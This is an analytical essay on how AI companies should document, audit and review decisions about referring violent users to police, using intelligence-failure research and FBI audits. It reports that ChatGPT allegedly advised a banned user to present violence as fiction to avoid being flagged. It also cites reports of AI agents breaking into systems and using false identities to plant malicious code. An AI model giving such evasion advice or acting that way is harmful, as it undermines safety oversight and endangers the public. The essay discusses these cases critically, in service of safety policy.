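Luis's first reason is a fair point about the base rate, though Marta has presumably already allowed for it. His second is weak, and he might have seen this if the form had shown Marta's reply next to it before he signed. So the order in which people fill in the form matters. In a review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) found that people think more self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after deciding tend to look for ways to defend what they did.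 Luis should enter his estimate before he sees Owen's, and give his reasons before he closes the case.

The form should not accept "does not meet the threshold" as a reason, because that only restates the decision. OpenAI's public explanation of its June 2025 decision does little more than that. A record made at the time would show which version of the criterion staff applied, which messages they relied on and who made the decision. The version is easy to leave out, but it is essential at a company like OpenAI, which keeps revising its criteria.

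The "reopen if" entry might have mattered most in Van Rootselaar's case. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarised what the *Mother Jones* journalist Mark Follman had found in her chats. From her second account, she told ChatGPT about the ban, and it reportedly advised her to present violence as fictional or hypothetical so that her messages would "never get flagged again". She got this advice after staff had read her June messages, so it can't explain their decision.

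A user who talks about an earlier ban for violence gives the company an unusually good reason to look for the old file. Follman asked OpenAI whether it had ever flagged the second account and, if so, what it did. By late September OpenAI had not answered him, though it should be able to find the answer with one search of its records.

### Checking closed cases

Records also let a company check how good its decisions are. In a look-back review, staff re-examine closed or declined cases to find misses. The cases should include a random sample, because if staff reread only the cases that ended in an attack, hindsight will distort their judgement and they will learn nothing about the rest. Reviewers should write down their own decision on each case before they see the original one.

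In the invented set of 10,010 flagged accounts, the frontline reviewers dismiss 9,502, and two of those users later attack someone. A random sample of 500 dismissed cases would have only about a one in ten chance of including at least one attacker. A clean result would therefore be very weak evidence that the company had missed nobody.

The sample can still reveal bad decisions. If the second readers would have escalated 10 of the 500, that suggests about 190 disputed dismissals in the whole set. Nearly all of these users will be harmless, but if the first reviewer skipped half of the conversation in most of these cases, the company has found a problem it can fix.

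Where outcomes are known, the company can also score people's estimates. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each case, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for n cases is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. If Colin never hurts anyone, Marta's estimate of 0.05 scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and Luis's estimate of 0.005 scores 0.000025. If Colin attacks the supervisor, Marta scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and Luis scores about 0.99. Luis does slightly better in the first case and Marta in the second, but a single case is almost no evidence of how well either of them forecasts.

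Scoring has worked in intelligence. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them very good, if slightly too cautious. But many of the events those analysts were forecasting were common enough to learn from. Attacks are not, as a calculation for 1,000 cases that include 8 attackers shows:

| Reviewer's estimates | Brier score |
|---|---|
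| 0 for everyone | 0.00800 |
| 0.8% for everyone | 0.00794 |
| 5% for 100 users, 5 of whom attack; 0.33% for the other 900, 3 of whom attack | 0.00774 |

The third reviewer is far more useful than the first because they found most of the attackers in a tenth of the cases. Yet the scores differ by only about 3 per cent. One more or one fewer attack would change the first reviewer's score by 0.001, almost four times the gap between the best and worst scores in the table. If the company ranked reviewers who had handled different cases, the ranking would therefore mostly reflect luck.

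A better check is to group cases by estimate and count how often the predicted event happened in each group. If Marta gives each of 100 users a 1 in 20 chance of attacking someone and her estimates are right, about five should do so. By chance alone the number could easily be anywhere from two to nine, so even 100 cases would show only whether her estimates were far off.

Unknown outcomes cause a worse problem. A company may not know a user's real name, and police often have no reason to tell it what happened. If it hears about only half of the attacks and counts silence as a harmless outcome, its records will show attacks in 2.5 per cent of the cases that Marta accurately rated at 5 per cent. Her manager might tell her to stop exaggerating, and her estimates would then become too low. Referrals also distort the figures, because a police visit may prevent the attack that the reviewer predicted.

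The company should therefore record "unknown" as a separate outcome. It could also score reviewers' predictions of more common events, such as whether the user opens another account, asks about weapons again or turns out to own a gun. A reviewer who can't predict any of these is probably not much good at predicting attacks either, although none of them is the same as an attack and plenty of gun owners are harmless.

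### Ottawa asks OpenAI to look again

The Canadian government asked OpenAI for a look-back review soon after the Tumbler Ridge attack. On 4 March 2026, Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, spoke to Sam Altman by video and asked that OpenAI re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer any to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request was sensible because O'Leary had told Solomon a week earlier that the June account would have met the company's new criteria, and other accounts might have met them too.

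It is unclear what OpenAI agreed to. Osman reported that, according to Solomon, Altman had said reassessments were already under way, but the company would not comment on the request. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to apply the new standards retroactively. A spokesperson told BetaKit about other steps, such as stronger referral criteria, but did not specifically confirm the retroactive review. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* said it did not know whether OpenAI had consented to the review.

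Nine months later, there is still no public count of the cases OpenAI reread or of any it referred as a result. Solomon's request, as the press reported it, set no deadline and did not require OpenAI to publish totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the company did the work thoroughly or did very little. He did get a promise of a report, which he planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine, but it would cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk offenders and people who repeatedly break its rules rather than its past decisions.

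Rereading every flag from a year could take a small team a very long time, especially if "every message" included messages from users outside Canada. The job would be shorter if the company had recorded its reason for each decision not to escalate, because it could start with the cases where the reason was that there was no sign of imminent planning. Without those records, it would have to search for those cases with software or reread everything.

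OpenAI has since promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. According to Rijo, OpenAI says the report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety problems. It will also include anonymised examples, new safeguards and policy changes, and "relevant data to support these findings". OpenAI did not commit to particular figures. Rijo noted that it had not promised figures for referrals by country, banned accounts or chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

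A report that starts in July 2026 will not cover the decision of June 2025 or the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was supposedly reassessing old flags, unless the company chooses to include them. The examples may be interesting, but OpenAI will pick them, and a company naturally prefers cases that reflect well on it, such as one in which it saved a child.

Five totals would be more useful: how many users the frontline reviewers recommended for referral, how many the company referred, how many it declined to refer, how many refusals it reversed on appeal, and how many it reversed after a look-back review. None of these totals would identify a user or help anyone evade the software. The number declined would let outsiders put the number of referrals in context, which they can't do now.

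### The case against keeping records

If Colin kills his supervisor, the family's lawyers will ask for Colin's file and find Marta's "1 in 20", the word "declined" and Luis's name. That page would be very damaging, and both the company's lawyers and its staff would see the danger. A reviewer who expects to be quoted in court may write that there is "some concern", as Kent's poets would have done, and give their real opinion by phone. The company's written records would then be too vague to mean anything.

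Leaving the file empty wouldn't offer much protection, though. British Columbia's lawyers included the June recommendation in their complaint by citing whistleblowers and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Tech Times UK. Staff will also still send emails and chat messages, which lawyers can demand. If Luis had good reasons for saying no, the record is the best proof of them. The company will probably wish the record didn't exist if his reasons were bad, but the family would then have a strong claim to see it.

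Some evidence from medicine suggests that frankness need not lead to more lawsuits. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun to investigate their own errors, admit them to patients and offer compensation. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and stays. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. A hospital can also settle one patient's claim far more easily than a company can settle 37 lawsuits over a massacre.

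Legislators could also keep part of the record out of lawsuits. American states generally stop lawyers from using hospitals' internal peer reviews in malpractice cases, so that doctors will criticise one another honestly. A similar rule could cover look-back reviews at AI companies and leave the original decision record open to the courts. Families would still learn who decided what and why, but they would lose the company's most candid account of its own mistakes, which some would find very hard to accept.

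Until such a law exists, a company might be tempted to send every record through its lawyers and call it legal advice. Courts don't generally protect ordinary business records just because a lawyer received a copy. This practice would also give lawyers an informal say over referrals.

Privacy is a more serious objection than embarrassment, since someone who stole Colin's file could blackmail him with it. In Europe he could also ask for a copy of his personal data and, unless an exception applied, might learn what Marta thought of him.

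Under ICD 203, analysts may include information that identifies a person only where a specific analytic purpose requires it. Applied to Colin's case, this means keeping only the three passages Marta relied on. The company can also store his identity separately under a case number and let only the people handling the case link it to the passages.

After two years without anything new, the company could delete Colin's name and messages and remove anything that identifies him from the written reasons, but keep the rest of those reasons, the estimates, the criterion and the decision. The remaining record would be enough to study how the team decides, though any deletion of this kind means the company could not recognise Colin if he came back in the third year. Look-back reviews have to happen before the deletion date, since nobody can check a judgement against messages that no longer exist. The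 company must also suspend deletion for any case likely to end in court, because American judges can punish a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep.

Filling in Colin's form for every dismissed account would also be tedious. At 15 minutes each, the 9,502 accounts would take almost 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and reviewers would soon be pasting in the same sentences. ICD 203 warns analysts against such boilerplate when they explain a change of view. Teams should require the full form only when a reviewer recommended a referral and someone rejected it. The invented set has about 451 such cases, which would take around 113 hours. An obviously harmless flag needs only one line giving the reason for closing it.

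Even with a short form, Luis could protect himself by learning which phrases satisfy an auditor and using them whatever he really thinks. A company could check for this by giving an outsider a few dozen records with the decisions hidden and asking which users the company had referred. If the outsider can't do better than chance, the written reasons probably had little to do with the decisions.

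## How well earlier reforms worked, and how far the comparison holds

Referral officers, appeals and dated records look sensible on paper, as did most of the reforms that governments adopted after earlier disasters. Some of those reforms have now been in place long enough to judge.

### Why each fix brings a new weakness

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that reorganisation can ever stop intelligence agencies from failing. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge, and reforms don't last. A new procedure takes up staff time every week, but the attack it should catch may not come for years, so people gradually stop following it. Betts blamed leaders more than analysts for the worst failures, because leaders often dismiss correct warnings.

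He also found a drawback in each of the usual remedies. E-IR, a website on international relations, summarises his objections, and most of them apply to a trust and safety team too:

| Remedy | New weakness | Version at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | When every threat counts as serious, people stop noticing the ones that are | Refer every user who writes something alarming |
| Put competing views before the leader | The leader picks the view that suits an existing policy | Send an executive both Marta's opinion and Luis's |
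| Appoint a devil's advocate | People discount objections that someone had to make, and may then discount sincere ones | Ask a colleague to argue for calling the police |
| Merge rival agencies | The rivalries return inside the merged agency | Combine the harassment and violence teams |
| Teach leaders about their own biases | They have no time for it | Send executives on a course |

Several of Betts's examples come from the Yom Kippur War. After Israel failed to foresee the war, Israelis proposed a special intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. The United States already had a counterpart to each and had also failed to foresee the war. Betts also reported, citing another scholar, that David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, wrongly predicted an attack in May 1973. Because of that mistake,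 he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers by October, when he was right.

Requiring managers to see a user's original messages could lead them to neglect the analysis. In 1973 officials trusted finished assessments and disregarded the raw signs that contradicted them. During the Cyprus crisis a year later, according to a Senate committee, American decision-makers concentrated on the latest raw reports and gave too little attention to considered analysis. A manager who skims the messages from Colin's ninth evening and ignores Marta's assessment would be repeating the mistake over Cyprus.

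Betts called intelligence failures inevitable, but he accepted that modest reforms can make them rarer. He still preferred incremental changes to radical ones in a book that FAS (2007) reviewed after the post-9/11 reorganisation. If a service has a 10 per cent chance of a major failure each year, it has an 88 per cent chance of at least one over 20 years. Reforms that halve the yearly risk only lower that chance to 64 per cent. If a failure then happened, most people would say the reforms hadn't worked, even though the expected number of failures over the 20 years had fallen from two to one.

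Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that a belief in fail-safe intelligence leads governments to spend too little on other defences, such as border checks and vaccine stocks. An AI company's equivalent is a chatbot that refuses to help with an attack, which protects people even when the reviewers miss the attacker.

### Comparing failures with successes

Erik Dahl, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, was more optimistic. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl, 2013) compared successful attacks with attacks that intelligence helped to stop.

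In the half of the book on conventional war, Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called AF. To test their guess that AF was Midway, they had the base there broadcast that it was short of fresh water, and soon decoded a Japanese message saying AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed the codebreakers and had his carriers waiting. The half on terrorism covers the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and a 1993 plot to blow up landmarks in New York, which the FBI stopped with the help of an informant among the plotters. Dahl then tests his explanation on a range of smaller cases.

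He concluded that attacks fail when agencies obtain precise warnings and decision-makers are willing to act on them. General warnings rarely create urgency, according to the synopsis on AbeBooks. START, a terrorism research consortium, says the book challenges the common view that agencies fail because they lack the imagination to "connect the dots".

Studying successes is an improvement, but it doesn't settle how much each factor matters. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly considered the commanders' willingness to listen the major difference between Pearl Harbor and Midway. But Nimitz also had a target and an approximate date for the Midway attack, and Kimmel had neither before Pearl Harbor. It is hard to judge whether a leader was receptive except by whether the leader acted, so that half of the theory is difficult to disprove. Foiled plots may also have been easier to stop, since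 terrorists who confide in an informant are probably less careful than those who don't.

Dahl found that vague warnings seldom lead to anything, but this does not necessarily justify OpenAI's old referral threshold, which required signs of imminent planning. The codebreakers had a suspicion and found an easy way to check it instead of waiting for a precise warning. In Colin's case, a similar check would take an investigator an hour.

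### What changed after 9/11

In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence and wrote into law the new National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies share information. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. The month before, his father had told the American embassy in Nigeria that he was worried about his son's extremism. The government held that report and other intelligence about the plot, but nobody connected them. The passengers survived because the bomb didn't work properly. In an interview soon afterwards, Betts called such failures "timeless problems" (Betts and Gwertzman, *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*).

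The FBI's record is better documented because the Justice Department's inspector general has audited it. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent Extremists* (DOJ OIG, 2020) lists six attacks by people the FBI had already assessed or investigated, from Fort Hood in 2009 to Fort Lauderdale airport in 2017.

Two years before the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, an FBI agent closed an assessment of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the bombers, but set an alert in case he travelled abroad. Tsarnaev went to Russia, and the FBI did nothing. The agent may not have received the alert, but he said he would have ignored it anyway because he had closed the case. His supervisors thought the trip warranted further investigation. A condition for reopening a case works only if someone knows that it is their job to reopen it.

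The FBI reviewed its procedures after most of the six attacks. In 2015 it told field offices to run certain database checks and interview the subject of each terrorism assessment, and later found that offices hadn't complied. A 2016 review made 25 recommendations, some of which repeated earlier ones.

In 2017 the FBI carried out a larger look-back review than any AI company is known to have attempted. Field offices re-examined every terrorism assessment they had closed in the previous three years, and the review found that 6 per cent needed more work. DOJ OIG found that offices then left nearly 40 per cent of those cases untouched for 18 months. When the FBI looked again, it decided that about two-thirds of the neglected cases needed more investigation. Headquarters staff were supposed to check a sample of the files, but they could choose which files to check, and one staff member picked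 "easy" ones.

Some things improved. FBI headquarters must now approve the closing of each terrorism assessment. From 2015 to 2018 the FBI arrested 65 people who, it says, intended to carry out an attack and had a method or target in mind. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that for about 97 per cent of assessments of the main type from 2020 to 2024, supervisors completed all the required 30-day reviews on time. But a review done on time can still be poor, and the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules, so it admits that it probably undercounts them.

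The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after 9/11 partly to bring scattered information together, also repeated an old mistake. Divisions of its intelligence arm passed tips back and forth for weeks before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, much as the Phoenix memo had been stuck between two FBI units. CBS News reported that the intelligence arm issued its bulletin two days after the attack.

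### The tip line after Parkland

After the Parkland shooting, the FBI began putting reported threats to life into the system it used for terrorism tips. Since January 2019, tip line staff have had to decide whether a report describes a threat to life and, if it does, send it to a field office. The field office then has 24 hours to take all necessary steps.

The number of tips also grew. After the mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton in 2019, it rose from 22,000 a week to more than 30,000, according to The Washington Times (2019). Five years later the FBI was receiving an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, or about 30,000 a week (The Washington Times, 2024), so the level reached in the 2019 surge had become normal. The FBI's 2016 review had already described "investigative desensitization" among agents who had handled too many hoaxes and malicious accusations, which is the problem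 Betts predicted for anyone who treats every threat as serious.

A 2024 audit of how the FBI handled reports of child sexual abuse shows that tips can still be mishandled after they leave the tip line. The inspector general, Horowitz (2024), credited the FBI with new training, policies and systems, but said that 42 of the 327 case files his staff reviewed contained incidents needing immediate attention. In one case, the tip line transferred a complaint about child sex trafficking to a field office. Auditors found no evidence of the phone call that FBI policy required, and the office took its first documented steps five and eight months later (RedState's *Inspector General Exposes FBI's Mishandling of Child Abuse Investigations in Damning Report*, 2024). In another, a registered sex offender allegedly abused a child for 15 months after the FBI first heard about him, according to Connecticut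 Public (2024). An FBI official told reporters that the bureau had handled the "vast majority" of its work properly and that the burden on agents was overwhelming (ABC News' *Justice Department watchdog finds flaws in FBI's reporting of sex crimes against children*).

Nobody knows whether the tip line now catches a larger share of real killers. According to GAO, the FBI opened and closed about 6,800 assessments of its main type over threats to life from 2018 to 2024, and turned about 12 per cent of them into investigations. The rest will include cases where the person was joking or was deterred by a visit from an agent, and perhaps some that the FBI misjudged. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that published the restricted report, noted that the report has no figures for convictions.

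Counting attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the number varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to the tip line. The FBI counted 24 "active shooter" incidents in 2024 and 34 in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report*. The 2025 count is also disputed. Riedman, in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, points out that it omits the attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis.

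### The cases nobody investigates

Betts quoted a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he denied it. He was wrong about both world wars but still right about 96 per cent of the time.

An inquiry into either war would have found a complacent official ignoring warnings. It would probably not have examined the other 45 years, when the same complacency did no harm. Most of this field's evidence about warnings comes from such inquiries, so readers can easily mistake an ordinary habit for the cause of a disaster.

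An inquiry into ten attacks by an AI company's users might find that in eight of them a manager had turned down a referral after reading only a summary. But if managers decide 80 per cent of all cases from summaries, the habit is no more common before attacks than at other times, and the finding doesn't show whether it led managers to miss them.

Now suppose managers decide from a summary in only 2,000 of 10,000 cases. Eight of those 2,000 end in an attack (0.4 per cent), compared with two of the other 8,000 (0.025 per cent). Cases decided from a summary are then 16 times as likely to end in an attack, which is a good reason to investigate the habit. Yet 99.6 per cent of them end without an attack, so managers could follow the habit for years and sincerely believe it was safe.

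The FBI's look-back review provides part of the missing comparison. In it, the bureau judged only 6 per cent of all closed assessments deficient, whereas later reviews criticised its handling of at least four of the six attackers. The gap suggests that careless assessments are riskier, but it is probably smaller than it looks. The reviewers of the attackers' files knew about the deaths and searched much harder than the field offices, which were mostly checking their own work against a questionnaire.

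### An agency and a company

| | Intelligence agency or FBI | AI company | Lesson that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Detecting threats is its job | Detecting threats is a side effect of selling a product | Give a named person the job |
| Legal duties | FBI policy requires staff to evaluate every terrorism threat they receive | No general US federal duty to report planned violence | Write down the threshold and who applies it |
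| Volume | Thousands of tips a day | Millions of conversations | Save the full procedure for cases that a reviewer escalates |
| Other evidence | Police records, informants, other agencies | Mostly what the user typed | Pass on the original words and list what nobody has checked |
| Power to investigate | Can interview people and watch them | Can read messages, ask questions or close the account | Involve someone who can find out more |
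| Commercial pressure | Little, though budgets and politics matter | Growth, reputation and lawsuits | Keep people who answer for these from vetoing a referral |
| Duties to users | Constitutional rights of people in the US, far fewer duties to foreign targets | Privacy promises to paying customers | Limit who reads a file and how long it lasts |

Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War are the weakest matches. In both cases, analysts watched one enemy for years, and the whole leadership shared a belief about what that enemy would do. A trust and safety reviewer deals with thousands of strangers for a few minutes each. The lesson about explaining away each sign in turn still applies within a long conversation such as Colin's, but a company has no single "Conception" about all its users. Its work is much more like the FBI tip line's, so the evidence about transfers, closed cases and forgotten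 alerts should count for more than the evidence from the military surprises.

Even the FBI's tip line receives different information from what an AI company has. The Parkland caller knew Nikolas Cruz personally. An AI company doesn't know its users, but it may have months of their own messages, which the FBI would generally need legal process to get. Neither has all the information, which is a good reason for them to talk to each other sooner.

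The FBI can also look more closely before deciding. In an assessment, which needs no evidence of a crime, agents may search records, use informants and follow someone without a court order. When an AI company decides to wait for more evidence, it can usually do little except see what the user types next. This is an argument for referring a case on weaker evidence than the FBI would need to open a full investigation, though doing so would bring more people under suspicion. GAO counted about 1,100 FBI assessments of the main type since 2018 in sensitive categories such as public officials, religious groups and the news media, and the Cato Institute regards the whole practice as a threat to free speech.

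Fear of overwhelming the authorities is a poor reason for OpenAI's present caution. The FBI receives 4,300 tips a day, or almost 400,000 a quarter, while OpenAI makes about 200 referrals in the same period. Ten times as many referrals would barely add to the FBI's workload, though even one bad referral might burden a small-town police force. The concern about volume would be much stronger if every AI company started sending everything its software flagged.

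Duties to the people under review limit look-back reviews in both settings. The FBI's lawyers warned in 2017 that running new database checks on people whose cases agents had closed properly could infringe their civil liberties. Some offices ran the checks anyway, and the New York office reopened a small percentage of its cases as a result. An AI company should consider the same objection before it rereads old conversations. A change in its threshold for escalation would justify a review better than curiosity would.

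In the commercial pressure they face, AI companies are more like social media companies than like any intelligence agency. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, recalls that platforms maximised engagement without enough expert advice, that governments responded to crises with blunt laws, and that companies took years to share information about terrorist content. Sharing works well for a known propaganda video, because every company can block the same file. Sharing Colin's name would be far riskier, because one reviewer's mistake might cut him off from every chatbot.

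### Easterly's comparison with 9/11

In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compared recent AI incidents with the warning signs before 9/11. In her essay, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic agent that used false identities to try to plant malicious code. She worries that people will dismiss such incidents because they did little harm.

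She proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. It would work out the most dangerous plausible explanation for the latest incidents, list the evidence for and against it, and report to one senior White House official. That official would have the authority to act, which makes this proposal better than most calls to piece together scattered warnings. The council would also let companies learn about one another's incidents, which they might otherwise keep to themselves.

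The analogy is weaker when used to interpret the evidence. In 2001 the arrests, travel and intercepted messages mostly pointed to one organisation that had already killed Americans and said it would do so again. The AI incidents may instead be linked by a contractor's mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If so, several of the warnings had partly the same cause, and counting them separately exaggerates the danger. The mistake would not fully explain the incidents, because an open connection allows an agent to break into another company's computers but doesn't make it do so.

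Easterly's other examples, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, are all disasters, so they can't show how often similar warnings were not followed by one. Dahl's work also suggests that a weekly account of what might go wrong is likely to be too general to make anyone act. The White House official might well stop reading after a year of 52 frightening stories and no catastrophe.

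The council could avoid some of this by having engineers repeat a test on the same AI model, with the internet connection closed or the instructions changed, to see whether it misbehaves again. The CIA had no comparable way to find out what al-Qaeda would do in the summer of 2001.
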